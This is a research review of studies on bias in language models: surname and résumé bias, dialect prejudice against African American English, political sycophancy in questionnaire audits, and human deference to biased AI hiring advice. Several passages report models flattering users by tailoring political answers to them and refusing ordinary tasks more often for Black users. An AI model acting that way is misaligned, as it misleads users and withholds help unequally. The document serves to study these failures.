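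The study closest to the Chilean one is *Algorithmic Inheritance* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes, 2025), which tested American and Thai surnames on GPT-4o-mini. Given only a name, the model rated people with Thailand's royally bestowed surnames 0.66 points more intelligent out of 10 than people with common ones. These surnames no longer had a significant effect when everyone had strong qualifications. When everyone had weak qualifications, an advantage of 0.09 points remained, with a range that just included zero. The researchers conclude that qualifications reduce the bias without eliminating it, but these results are weak evidence that any of it remains.

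The kind of evidence in the prompt also seems to matter. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas de León, Haim and Nyarko (2025) found that relevant numbers could counteract bias linked to names, whereas descriptive details had inconsistent effects and sometimes made it worse. The Chilean profiles came with a numerical formula, which may have made bias unusually easy to counteract.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that differences by socioeconomic status inside models showed up in their behaviour, while differences by race and gender mostly did not. This makes it less likely that models ignore class regardless of the evidence they are given. Adding the person's occupation to the prompt generally reduced the disparities.

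### When full résumés don't prevent bias

The formula above describes an assessor who uses group membership as a clue to ability. A model that simply favours one group adds the same bonus however good the evidence is. Two hiring studies found gaps that remained even with a full résumé.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 résumés written for real Singaporean job advertisements and added details that hint at ethnicity and gender, such as languages, hobbies and volunteering, without changing the qualifications. The 18 models tended to favour details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, both when choosing between résumés and when scoring each one separately. The separate scores matter more here because the models were not forced to choose. But the study counted how often each group reached the top score for a job, which treats a résumé one point below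 the top the same as one far below it, so a tiny difference in scores can look large.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés with different names. The models showed very little bias when a simple prompt warned against it. When the researchers added a company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, differences in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. A strict cut-off can't magnify a small difference in scores that much. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations changes the share who pass by at most 4 percentage points, wherever the cut-off is.

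The evidence about each candidate was the same in both settings, so good evidence doesn't prevent unequal treatment in every context. The gaps also favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, the opposite of what the usual associations predict. An auditor who relied on a word test could have been wrong about which applicants were at a disadvantage.

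## Judgements from dialect: African American English

People's writing can reveal their background even when they don't give a name or mention race. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models judge people by their dialect. It focused on African American English (AAE), which has its own consistent grammar. In AAE, "he be working" means that he works regularly. The study, published in *Nature*, made hidden prejudice in chatbots widely known. Gupta's Science News report, *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect*, opened with the sentence "ChatGPT is a closet racist."

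### Matched guise probing

Since the 1960s, researchers have played listeners recordings in two languages or dialects and asked them to judge the speakers. If the content is the same, any difference in the judgements should come from the way of speaking. Hofmann and colleagues adapted this *matched guise* technique to language models.

The researchers mainly used 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a translation into Standard American English (SAE). One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into prompts such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and recorded the probability the model assigned to each of 37 adjectives as the next word. They also used tweets in the two dialects that weren't translations of each other, because people who write differently often write about different things too.

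The association score for an adjective compares its probabilities after the two versions:

*q* = average over all pairs of ln(probability after the AAE tweet ÷ probability after the SAE tweet)

Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.004 after one AAE tweet and 0.002 after its translation. The ratio is 2, and its logarithm, 0.69, is the score for that pair. If "lazy" is equally probable after both versions of a second tweet, that pair scores 0, and the average of the two scores is about 0.35. A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with AAE.

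Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-4 associated most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named Black people instead of quoting a tweet, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose the words that best described ethnic groups. The models' associations with AAE were closest to the 1933 answers about African Americans, and on average more negative. The comparison is loose, because the people described a named group while the models described whoever wrote a tweet. But the scoring method alone can't explain the negative words, since it produced positive ones when the prompt named race.

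The shifts in probability were moderate. In GPT-3.5, the 1933 stereotypes scored 0.187 higher on average than the other adjectives, so AAE raised their probability by about 21 per cent relative to the rest.

### Jobs and mock trials

The researchers next replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The models associated AAE most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. Across the 65 occupations with a prestige rating, the association with AAE explained 19 per cent of the variance in prestige.

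Much of this result comes from older models. The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports 29 per cent for GPT-2 but only 2 per cent for GPT-3.5, and the GPT-3.5 figure is not statistically significant. GPT-4 is missing because OpenAI didn't release enough of its probabilities. The job test is another association score, using occupations such as "professor" in place of adjectives such as "lazy". It involved no vacancies or qualifications, and no model chose between applicants.

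The mock trials tested something closer to a decision. In one, the prompt described a person accused of a crime, included a tweet as the person's statement, and ended with "He should be". The researchers compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted". In the other, the person had committed first-degree murder, and the choice was between a life sentence and a death sentence.

| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, SAE | Death, AAE | Death, SAE |
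|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| All | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

Every difference except T5's was statistically significant. The gap in convictions was larger in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than in the older models, so this result is not limited to obsolete models, though the job result may be.

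The percentages reflect how the defendant's words shifted the probabilities of the verdicts, not how often the models would have written each verdict. One verdict may be more probable than the other whatever the defendant says, so the researchers divided each verdict's probability by its value when the prompt contained no statement, and counted the verdict with the higher result. Suppose "convicted" has a probability of 0.6 without a statement and 0.5 with one, while "acquitted" stays at 0.2. Conviction is still two and a half times as probable, but the method counts an acquittal because the statement made conviction relatively less likely. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the words, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 would sentence 10.5 per cent of AAE speakers to death.

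### From a mock trial to a court or an employer

The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, and the models had no other evidence. Hofmann and colleagues left evidence out on purpose to measure the effect of dialect alone. But adding the same evidence to both versions couldn't have created a gap between them, and it would have shown how much of the gap remained once the model had relevant information. With Chilean surnames, almost none of the gap remained when the model had such information.

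The trials therefore show that dialect can change a model's judgement when the model has almost no other information. That is a good reason not to ask a model to judge someone's character from a few lines of text. The trials don't measure how many more defendants a court would convict if a judge consulted a model that had a full case file. The researchers also considered having the models write out their verdicts, but some would have needed *jailbreaking*, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety training. Such a model might have refused an ordinary user who asked for a death sentence.

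A hiring program that reads only CVs may rarely encounter AAE, because many applicants write their CVs in SAE whatever they speak at home. A program that reads social media posts or interview transcripts would encounter it more often, and Hofmann and colleagues note that some recruiters already use automated analysis of applicants' posts. A useful test would give a model pairs of interview transcripts with the same qualifications and equally good answers, one in AAE and one in SAE, and measure how much its decisions differ. None of the dialect studies discussed here did this.

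The *Nature* paper also did not correlate the strength of a model's stereotypes with the size of its decision gap, although the preprint's title includes the word "predicts". The published tables allow a rough check. Ranked from weakest to strongest average stereotypes, the models are T5, GPT-2, RoBERTa and GPT-3.5. The conviction gaps of the last three rise in the same order, from 3.7 to 11.8 to 18.0 points. The death penalty gaps of all four fit less well, at 0.1, 10.2, 3.4 and 10.8 points. These results give the stereotype score mild support, but three or four models are too few to establish that it predicts decisions.

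### What human feedback changed

Developers commonly train chatbots on *human feedback*, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained this way, with GPT-3.5, which was. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives the models linked to explicit mentions of Black people rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For adjectives linked to AAE, the average rose from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance.

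The researchers conclude that feedback training hides racism without removing it. The surface improvement is clear, and GPT-3.5's associations with AAE were clearly still very negative. It is less certain that feedback training has no effect on these associations, because the comparison covers only one pair of models and a non-significant difference doesn't show that the two are equivalent.

Their explanation is plausible. Most people recognise open racism and rate it poorly, but common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Feedback might even increase the bias. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) examined *reward models*, the programs that learn people's preferences and then score a chatbot's answers during training. According to Haq and Saldías (2026) in *Dialect vs Demographics*, its main result was that accuracy dropped by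 4 per cent on average for texts in African American Language.

### Dialect, or bad manners and typos?

Matched guise probing works only if the two versions of a tweet differ in dialect and nothing else. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) shows that the pairs often differ in other ways. The crowdworkers who translated the tweets were told to correct punctuation and remove emoticons. Many also removed swear words, against their instructions, and in over 10 per cent of pairs the AAE tweet contained more swearing than its translation. In those pairs, a model that calls the AAE tweet's writer "rude" may be responding to the swearing instead of the dialect.

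Hofmann and colleagues have a partial answer. They tested eight features of AAE separately, such as "finna" (about to) and the omission of "is" or "are", and each one evoked the stereotypes. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern. So dialect probably has a real effect, but the tweet pairs may exaggerate it.

The same doubt applies to a newer study that used the same pairs, *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026). It had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet alone, most differences were small to moderate. The largest were for traits such as articulation, where *d* was between 0.59 and 0.69, and the smallest was for determination, at under 0.2. This is roughly the pattern one would expect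 if the models were partly rating tidy writing, since correcting a tweet's punctuation makes its writer seem more articulate but hardly more determined.

Showing both versions together increased the differences, by an average of 52 per cent in DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4 had similarly shown more bias when it had to choose between two people.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, applied the method to housing and tested ten open-weight models. Negative adjectives were about 17 per cent more probable after AAE than after SAE. In the tenant-screening prompts they were only 3 per cent more probable, but positive adjectives such as "reliable" and "trustworthy" were about 20 per cent less probable. Like the job test, this measures word probabilities, not whether applicants get housing.

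As a check that other bias studies could copy, they also replaced the dialects with a trivial difference, such as liking red or liking blue, and the scores still moved. The dialect scores exceeded this baseline only modestly. In the prompts about choosing a roommate, AAE made both "dirty" and "clean" more probable, although a simple stereotype should raise one and lower the other. AAE was also much harder for the models to predict than SAE, so part of the score may reflect unfamiliar text rather than a negative judgement of the speaker.

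The models associated Nigerian Standard English with fewer negative adjectives than SAE, but Nigerian Pidgin with more, which is some evidence against a purely racial explanation. Abdullah and Orji infer that the models respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to the race or nationality it suggests.

### Implicit cues and stated identity

Later work doesn't support a general rule that models behave well when they are told someone's identity and badly when they have to infer it, as the *Nature* study might suggest. Kondapally and colleagues found that labelling a tweet as AAE often increased the bias when the model was given both versions, particularly in DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) likewise found more bias when the prompt named dialect speakers than when it used their dialect. GPT-5 Mini, the newest model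 in these studies, strongly associated dialect speakers with being uneducated.

These findings don't directly contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who named a race and not a dialect. Developers have worked hard to stop models from insulting Black people, but they may have done much less about the phrase "dialect speaker". If so, the result depends on whether training covered the particular label used, and an auditor has to test each label separately.

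Haq and Saldías compared how stated identity and dialect affect the answers users receive. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete about 2,200 sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a short biography, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no biography but gave the instruction in AAE, Singlish (Singaporean English) or SAE.

Qwen never refused. Gemma rarely refused outright either, but it often failed to do the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. The paper calls these replies *soft refusals*:

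| What the user's message contained | Soft refusals by Gemma | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Biography with "Black" | 630 | about 29% |
| AAE, no biography | 116 | about 5% |
| SAE, no biography | 95 | about 4% |
| Singlish, no biography | 16 | about 1% |

The counts suggest that the biography caused soft refusals and that leaving it out avoided them. This is a simpler explanation than the "dialect jailbreak" Haq and Saldías describe, in which dialect gets users past the model's safety filters. Users who wrote in AAE got slightly more soft refusals than users who wrote plain SAE, and the White and Singaporean biographies also produced 848 soft refusals between them.

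The gap between the biographies is more worrying. Changing only the word "White" to "Black" raised the estimated chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points. This is a difference in whether the model does what the user asked, though it was measured in one fairly small model and with a biography that few people would type.

The content changed as well. Asked about the politician Jesse Jackson Jr., the models referred vaguely to "legal trouble" when the biography described a Black or Singaporean person, but mentioned his conviction and prison sentence when the instruction was in AAE or Singlish. Across all the answers, the differences in tone were small. The researchers wrote the AAE instruction with help from a language model, and it began with "Yo", so some of the effect may come from its casual style.

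### The answers that AAE speakers get

AAE speakers are far more likely to ask a chatbot a question than to have one judge their character, so Harvey and colleagues tested Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. They used software to rewrite typical customer questions in five dialects, then typed them into the app. Rufus gave worse answers to the dialect versions, and typos widened the gap. For example, it gave washing instructions when asked "is this jacket machine washable?" but offered links to other jackets when asked "this here jacket machine washable?"

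A bad answer about a jacket does little harm, but the Rufus result is better evidence of harm than the mock trials, because Rufus is a real system that tens of millions of people can use and the task is ordinary. The error also need not come from a stereotype, since Rufus may simply have parsed the question incorrectly.

Dialect affects other tasks too. Harvey and colleagues describe earlier research in which native speakers of several English dialects judged replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found more stereotyping and condescension in the replies to less prestigious dialects. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six open-weight models were more likely to continue AAE text in SAE than in AAE. When the models labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral, the labels differed between the AAE and SAE versions for 15 to 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the model.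 Some of those differences may come from imperfect translation, but a company that uses such labels to sort complaints could still misread many of its AAE-speaking customers.

Making models write more AAE is not an obvious remedy. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites research in which African American users found writing tools alienating both when the tools failed to recognise the dialect and when they imitated it.

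Misunderstanding can also do serious harm in court. Harvey and colleagues recount the case of Warren Demesme, a suspect who asked the police for a "lawyer, dawg". Louisiana's Supreme Court treated this as an ambiguous reference to a "lawyer dog" rather than a clear request for a lawyer. A model that summarises police interviews could make the same mistake without associating AAE with crime, and a test based on adjectives would not detect that mistake.

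## Political questionnaires given to chatbots

Political audits usually ask a model for its opinions directly, unlike the tests described so far, which infer its bias without asking. Researchers give a chatbot a questionnaire written for people, convert its answers into a position on a left–right scale and report that position as the model's politics. Anyone who calls the model left-wing on this basis is predicting what it will tell its users.

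### How an audit produces a score

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, a list of 62 statements. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) scores strong agreement as 2, agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and strong disagreement as −2. It multiplies each score by 1 if the statement is right-wing and by −1 if it is left-wing, then takes the average. For example, a model might strongly disagree that the rich pay too much tax (−2 × 1 = −2) and agree that nobody should buy or sell land (1 × −1 = −1). Its average for these two statements would be −1.5, which is well to the left.

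Calling this score the model's politics assumes that it measures a stable trait, which there were already reasons to doubt. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that rewording the prompt could change the score significantly. Fine-tuning could too, and politically neutral text, such as mathematical formulae, shifted the score no differently from political text. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which tested eight models in 14 languages, concluded that running a questionnaire once is not enough.

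### Changing only the asker

Törnberg and Schimmel looked for a more systematic problem. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Besides the Political Compass, they used 25 political quiz questions and 1,540 survey questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

Real Democrats and Republicans had also answered the surveys, so their answers could be used to measure which party's supporters a model was closer to. For example, on a question with four ordered options, 60 per cent of Democrats might choose the first, 30 per cent the second and 10 per cent the third, while the Republican shares for the four options might be 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. If the model chooses the first option, Democrats are on average 0.5 steps away from it and Republicans 2 steps. Dividing by the maximum of 3 steps gives distances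 of 0.17 and 0.67, so the model is closer to the Democrats.

With no description of the asker, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires. Their Political Compass scores ran from −1.23 to −0.42. A model that mildly agreed with every statement would instead score +0.26, because the test has 36 right-wing statements and only 20 left-wing ones. On the surveys, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 57 to 63 per cent of the questions.

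The researchers then took the 500 survey questions that most divide the parties and added one sentence before each: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In another version, the asker was a progressive Democrat. For the 30 most divisive questions, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Asker | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats | How often models said the asker wanted the Democrats' answer |
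|---|---|---|
| Not described | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

With the conservative sentence, the share of questions on which a model was closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. On the Political Compass, the sentence moved five of the six models to the right of centre; GPT-5 went from −1.07 to +0.47. The progressive sentence moved the models much less. Measured by distance, its average shift was 0.010, compared with 0.081 for the conservative sentence. The paper's headline ratio of eight comes from these two averages.

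The difference in size is clear, but that ratio is unreliable because its denominator is close to zero. A different statistical model in the same paper gives a ratio of about 13, while the shares in the table suggest one nearer three.

### An inferred auditor, or no room to move?

Törnberg and Schimmel explain the pattern by *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Training on human feedback probably encourages it, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. On this account, a model given no information about the asker infers who it is. Asked to describe the person behind the questions, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94 per cent of the time, often because of the multiple-choice format. If they also assume that such a person wants progressive answers, part of the measured left lean comes from tailoring answers to that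 person. Telling a model that the asker is progressive would then change little, because its answers were already tailored to someone similar.

A ceiling effect could produce the same asymmetry even if the models were not imagining an auditor. A model that is already closer to Democrats on 75 per cent of questions can rise by only 25 points but fall by 75. The progressive sentence moved the models 10 to 17 points of a possible 23 to 30, and the conservative one moved them 28 to 62 of a possible 70 to 77. As shares of the possible movement, the two effects look similar.

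Törnberg and Schimmel's main statistical evidence is that models leaning further left by default moved further right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They argue that a model with firm left-wing views should have resisted the shift. They acknowledge that a ceiling would produce the same correlation. Some of the correlation also follows from arithmetic. If two models start at −1.2 and −0.4 and both end at +0.5, the one that started further left has moved further, whatever the reason. The correlation is also based on only six models, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98.

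The 75 per cent figure is ambiguous too. A model that treats the Democrats' answer as correct might well report that the asker wants to hear it, because people usually want correct answers. And when the models rated the unseen asker from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, just below the midpoint.

In a small but more informative follow-up experiment, the researchers introduced the asker as an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework or a retiree who had received the survey in the post. If the models leaned left mostly because they were tailoring their answers to an academic, the lean should have shrunk considerably for the retiree. The average distance from Democrats rose by only 0.032 for the retiree and 0.035 for the ordinary American, compared with 0.469 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. The models may be tailoring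 progressive answers to retirees as well, but it seems more likely that much of the lean is their default. Törnberg and Schimmel say they haven't shown that the lean would disappear under a neutral prompt, and they doubt that one is easy to write.

The ceiling explains why one cue had a larger effect than the other, but a single sentence about the asker still reversed most of the models' apparent politics, which is the finding that matters for prediction. However, a model could take "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributed to the reversal.

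### What an actual user would see

Other studies revealed the user's politics to the model in different ways and still found large shifts in its answers. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gave models a short biography of the user. Liberal users got more left-wing answers and conservative users more right-wing ones, and stated ideology had a far larger effect than race, gender, age or education. When a question used one side's preferred term instead of the other's, such as "illegal immigrants" for "undocumented migrants", open-weight models switched sides in 16.9 per cent of matched pairs and closed models in 4.2 per cent.

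Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that a model's default score would need at least two others alongside it to show how easily users sway the model. All 13 of their models moved towards the politics suggested by a label for the user's political type, but the models that moved most for a label tended to move least when the user argued for an opinion (correlation −0.76).

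*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) came closest to reproducing ordinary use. In 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, scripted users revealed their politics through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT adapted its position to every user, while Google's Gemma refused to take a side with anyone. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and almost never with anyone else. Grok accommodated only conservatives. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept to their positions regardless of the user's politics.

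Timoneda also compared two releases of Grok. The newer one no longer accommodated liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. Its average position stayed flat, so an auditor who tracked only the average would have missed the change.

A model's default score can therefore differ from what any of its users see. For example, a model might be closer to Democrats on 75 per cent of questions by default, 90 per cent when the user is progressive and 30 per cent when the user is conservative. If its users are half progressive and half conservative, and it can tell which is which, the average across users is 60 per cent, not 75. The default score should work better for people who reveal nothing about their politics, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations will have fewer such users.

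Even when a model is told nothing about the user, its score on general questions may not carry over to concrete ones. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a Swiss election questionnaire and then had them vote on 48 real referendums. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but on the referendums most were closest to parties of the centre and centre-right. Agreement shifted away from the left in all eight models that gave usable answers. Grok voted No on 94 per cent of the proposals and Mistral on 83 per cent, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

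A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its direction on the referendums. The correlation was −0.25, but with only eight models, the plausible range runs from about −0.8 to 0.55. The models also answered the questionnaire so similarly that there was little variation to predict from, which is another instance of the reliability paradox. Their shared move towards the centre is stronger evidence, and suggests that the label "left-wing" poorly predicted how they would respond to an actual bill, though some of the change may come from replacing a four-point scale with yes or no.

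### The developers' own tests

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI have built tests that assess chatbots' written answers instead of their questionnaire scores. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make matching requests from opposite political sides, such as one for arguments in favour of Democratic healthcare policies and one for arguments in favour of Republican ones. Another model grades whether both answers are equally helpful. A pair would score badly if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points. Separate scores record refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views.

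This is a covert-bias metric in the sense used here, because only comparing the two answers reveals the bias. It is also close to a decision gap, and can help predict whether a Democrat and a Republican who want the same kind of help will get equally good help, which no questionnaire measures.

In 2025, the scores for even-handedness were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. The ranking deserves some caution, partly because Claude ran with its usual system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation), which told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports that replacing Claude with GPT-5 as the grader changed Llama's score more than any other model's, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers in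 which one sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

Newer models score near the top even without those instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9 for its predecessor. But a chatbot that flatters everyone, by arguing enthusiastically for whatever each user already believes, can also score highly, because a pair passes when the two sides get equal treatment. The test uses one short prompt at a time, so it would miss a chatbot that adjusts its answers to suit the user after some small talk. It also weights all topics equally, so the average is a poor guide to how often users get a bad answer.

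OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) addresses the last problem, exposure. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics from five political angles, and had GPT-5 grade the answers for faults such as one-sided coverage, personal opinions and unjustified refusals. It then applied the same method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all responses showed any sign of political bias.

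The 0.01 per cent limit applies to all responses, including recipes and computer code. If 1 per cent of responses are about politics, fewer than 1 per cent of those are biased. If 0.1 per cent are about politics, the limit rises to 10 per cent. The post doesn't give the share of responses about politics, so someone who asks about abortion can't use the estimate to work out how likely a slanted answer is. A low rate can still mean many biased responses. Timoneda puts OpenAI's audience at over 900 million people a month, and if each received ten responses, 0.01 per cent of the total would be about 900,000 responses.

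The estimate also depends on what a grader can see in a single answer. A model that is slightly warmer towards one party might never give an answer that looks biased by itself, but a paired test could detect the difference. OpenAI also excluded answers that rely on web search, where the choice of sources could add further bias.

One of OpenAI's results appears to conflict with Törnberg and Schimmel's, but the two used different measures. OpenAI scored how biased answers were, and emotionally charged liberal prompts pulled its models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far answers to the questionnaires moved, and the conservative asker had the larger effect. If a model starts on the left, a small move further left can leave it less neutral than a larger move to the right. GPT-5, for example, moved a long way on the Political Compass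 for the conservative asker and ended up closer to the centre than it began.

Of these measures, only OpenAI's traffic estimate starts from answers that real users received. Forecasting harm from it would require OpenAI to report the rate among political answers alone, broken down by the information the model had about the user. It would also require measuring whether those answers changed anyone's mind.

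## People deciding on an AI's advice: hiring and household spending

An AI's biased advice has no effect until somebody acts on it, and employers often rely on human reviewers to catch the bias first. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 estimate that only 21 per cent of companies reject applicants without human review. Human review works as a safeguard only if reviewers notice a biased recommendation and overrule it, and Wilson and colleagues tested whether people do this.

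### Four equal candidates, three places

The 528 participants lived in the United States and took part online. For each job, they got a description and five résumés, and they had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant. The fifth had experience in a different line of work and was included mainly to catch participants who weren't reading the résumés.

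Names and club memberships, such as treasurer of the Asian Student Union, signalled race. A separate group of people had rated the work histories, and the researchers used the four most similar ones for each job, so the main candidates differed in little except race. There were three places for these four equal candidates, so one racial group had to get two places and the other only one. The study measured how often the White candidates got two places.

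The first round had no AI. In the next three, the résumés came with AI recommendations that the researchers had scripted. One round favoured neither group, and another recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The remaining round had a weaker preference, which the researchers matched to the default bias of real models. They had three language models rank résumés for the same jobs, and copied the share of White candidates in the top tenth, which was about 75 per cent. Other participants saw an equally strong preference for non-White candidates.

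After dropping rounds in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, and others that a set-up error had spoiled, the researchers had 1,526 shortlists:

| Share of AI recommendations favouring White candidates | Majority-White shortlists, high-status jobs | Majority-White shortlists, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| no AI | 49% | 41% |
| 100% | 90% | 85% |
| about 75% | 75% | 70% |
| 50% | 49% | 54% |
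| about 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 0% | 9% | 14% |

People who chose alone or with an even-handed AI showed no significant preference between the groups. With a biased AI, people's choices moved most of the way towards its recommendations, whichever group it favoured.

The 90 per cent is easy to misread. It is the share of shortlists with two White candidates and one non-White candidate, so every shortlist still had someone from each group. A White candidate's chance of an interview is the average number of White people on a shortlist divided by two:

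(0.904 × 2 + 0.096 × 1) ÷ 2 = 0.95

The same calculation gives a non-White candidate a 55 per cent chance. Without AI, the chance was about 75 per cent for both groups. With the milder bias, it was about 88 per cent for White candidates and 62 per cent for non-White candidates. The second figure is 71 per cent of the first, which would fall below the 80 per cent threshold of the four-fifths rule.

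### How far people really deferred

People's choices clearly changed a lot, but the evidence that they copied the milder bias almost exactly is weaker than it sounds. Wilson and colleagues draw that conclusion because the shortlists did not differ significantly from the recommendations. The gap between 54 and 70 per cent in the low-status column wasn't statistically significant either, so the study could have missed a fairly large departure from the AI's advice.

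Participants also lost nothing by deferring to the AI. The four main candidates were about equally good, and someone with no reason to prefer any of them might sensibly use the AI's recommendation as a tie-breaker. A recruiter who sees that the AI has passed over a clearly better applicant has a reason to object, and may also have to justify the choice to a manager. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data is almost impossible to access.

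Doubting the AI only partly protected people from its influence. Among those who afterwards called its recommendations poor, the chance of a majority-White shortlist for a high-status job still fell by about 45 points when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. People who said the recommendations were unimportant to them shifted by an average of only 4 points when the extreme AI recommended only White candidates for high-status jobs or only non-White candidates for low-status ones. When it did the reverse, they shifted by an average of 49 points. They may have recognised the first pattern as a familiar stereotype and discounted it. These comparisons were exploratory, but they suggest that people resist the biases they expect to see, so reviewers may not catch a covert one.

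*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates from a real recruitment platform, made by recruiters searching a CV database, by an AI matching system, or by the two combined. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more human deliberation led to fairer results. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had little time to deliberate, with four minutes for five résumés, so the experiment may exaggerate how much recruiters defer to AI. But recruiters who choose fairly by themselves won't necessarily correct a biased list, since Wilson and colleagues' participants also chose evenly when they weren't given biased AI recommendations.

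### Taking an IAT first

Some employers use the IAT in bias training, so Wilson and colleagues had some participants take one about race and status before screening candidates, and others take it afterwards. People who screened first favoured White candidates more for high-status jobs than for low-status ones. Taking the IAT first reduced or reversed this difference. Among those who took the IAT first, preference for Black and Hispanic candidates was about 13 points higher for high-status jobs. For Asian candidates, the main change was that preference for them was about 13 points lower for low-status jobs.

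The interaction between job status and task order was statistically significant (*p* = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was, so the 13-point difference is a trend that needs repeating. The significant result concerned job status in general and did not depend on what the AI recommended. Taking the IAT may have prompted people to think about stereotypes without making them more independent of the AI, although Wilson and colleagues present the test as a way to make people more resilient to biased AI.

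Neither the participants' IAT *scores* nor their stated beliefs about race and status helped to predict their choices. Allowing for stable differences between participants did not improve the statistical model either. If nearly everyone follows the same recommendations, people differ little in how much they discriminate, which leaves little for any test of the person to predict.

### After the AI has gone

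An earlier study suggests that a biased system may still influence people after it is removed. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, ran three experiments in which people did a simulated medical diagnosis task, some of them with suggestions from a biased AI. The suggestions affected their decisions, and when these participants then did the task without help, they made the same errors the AI had made.

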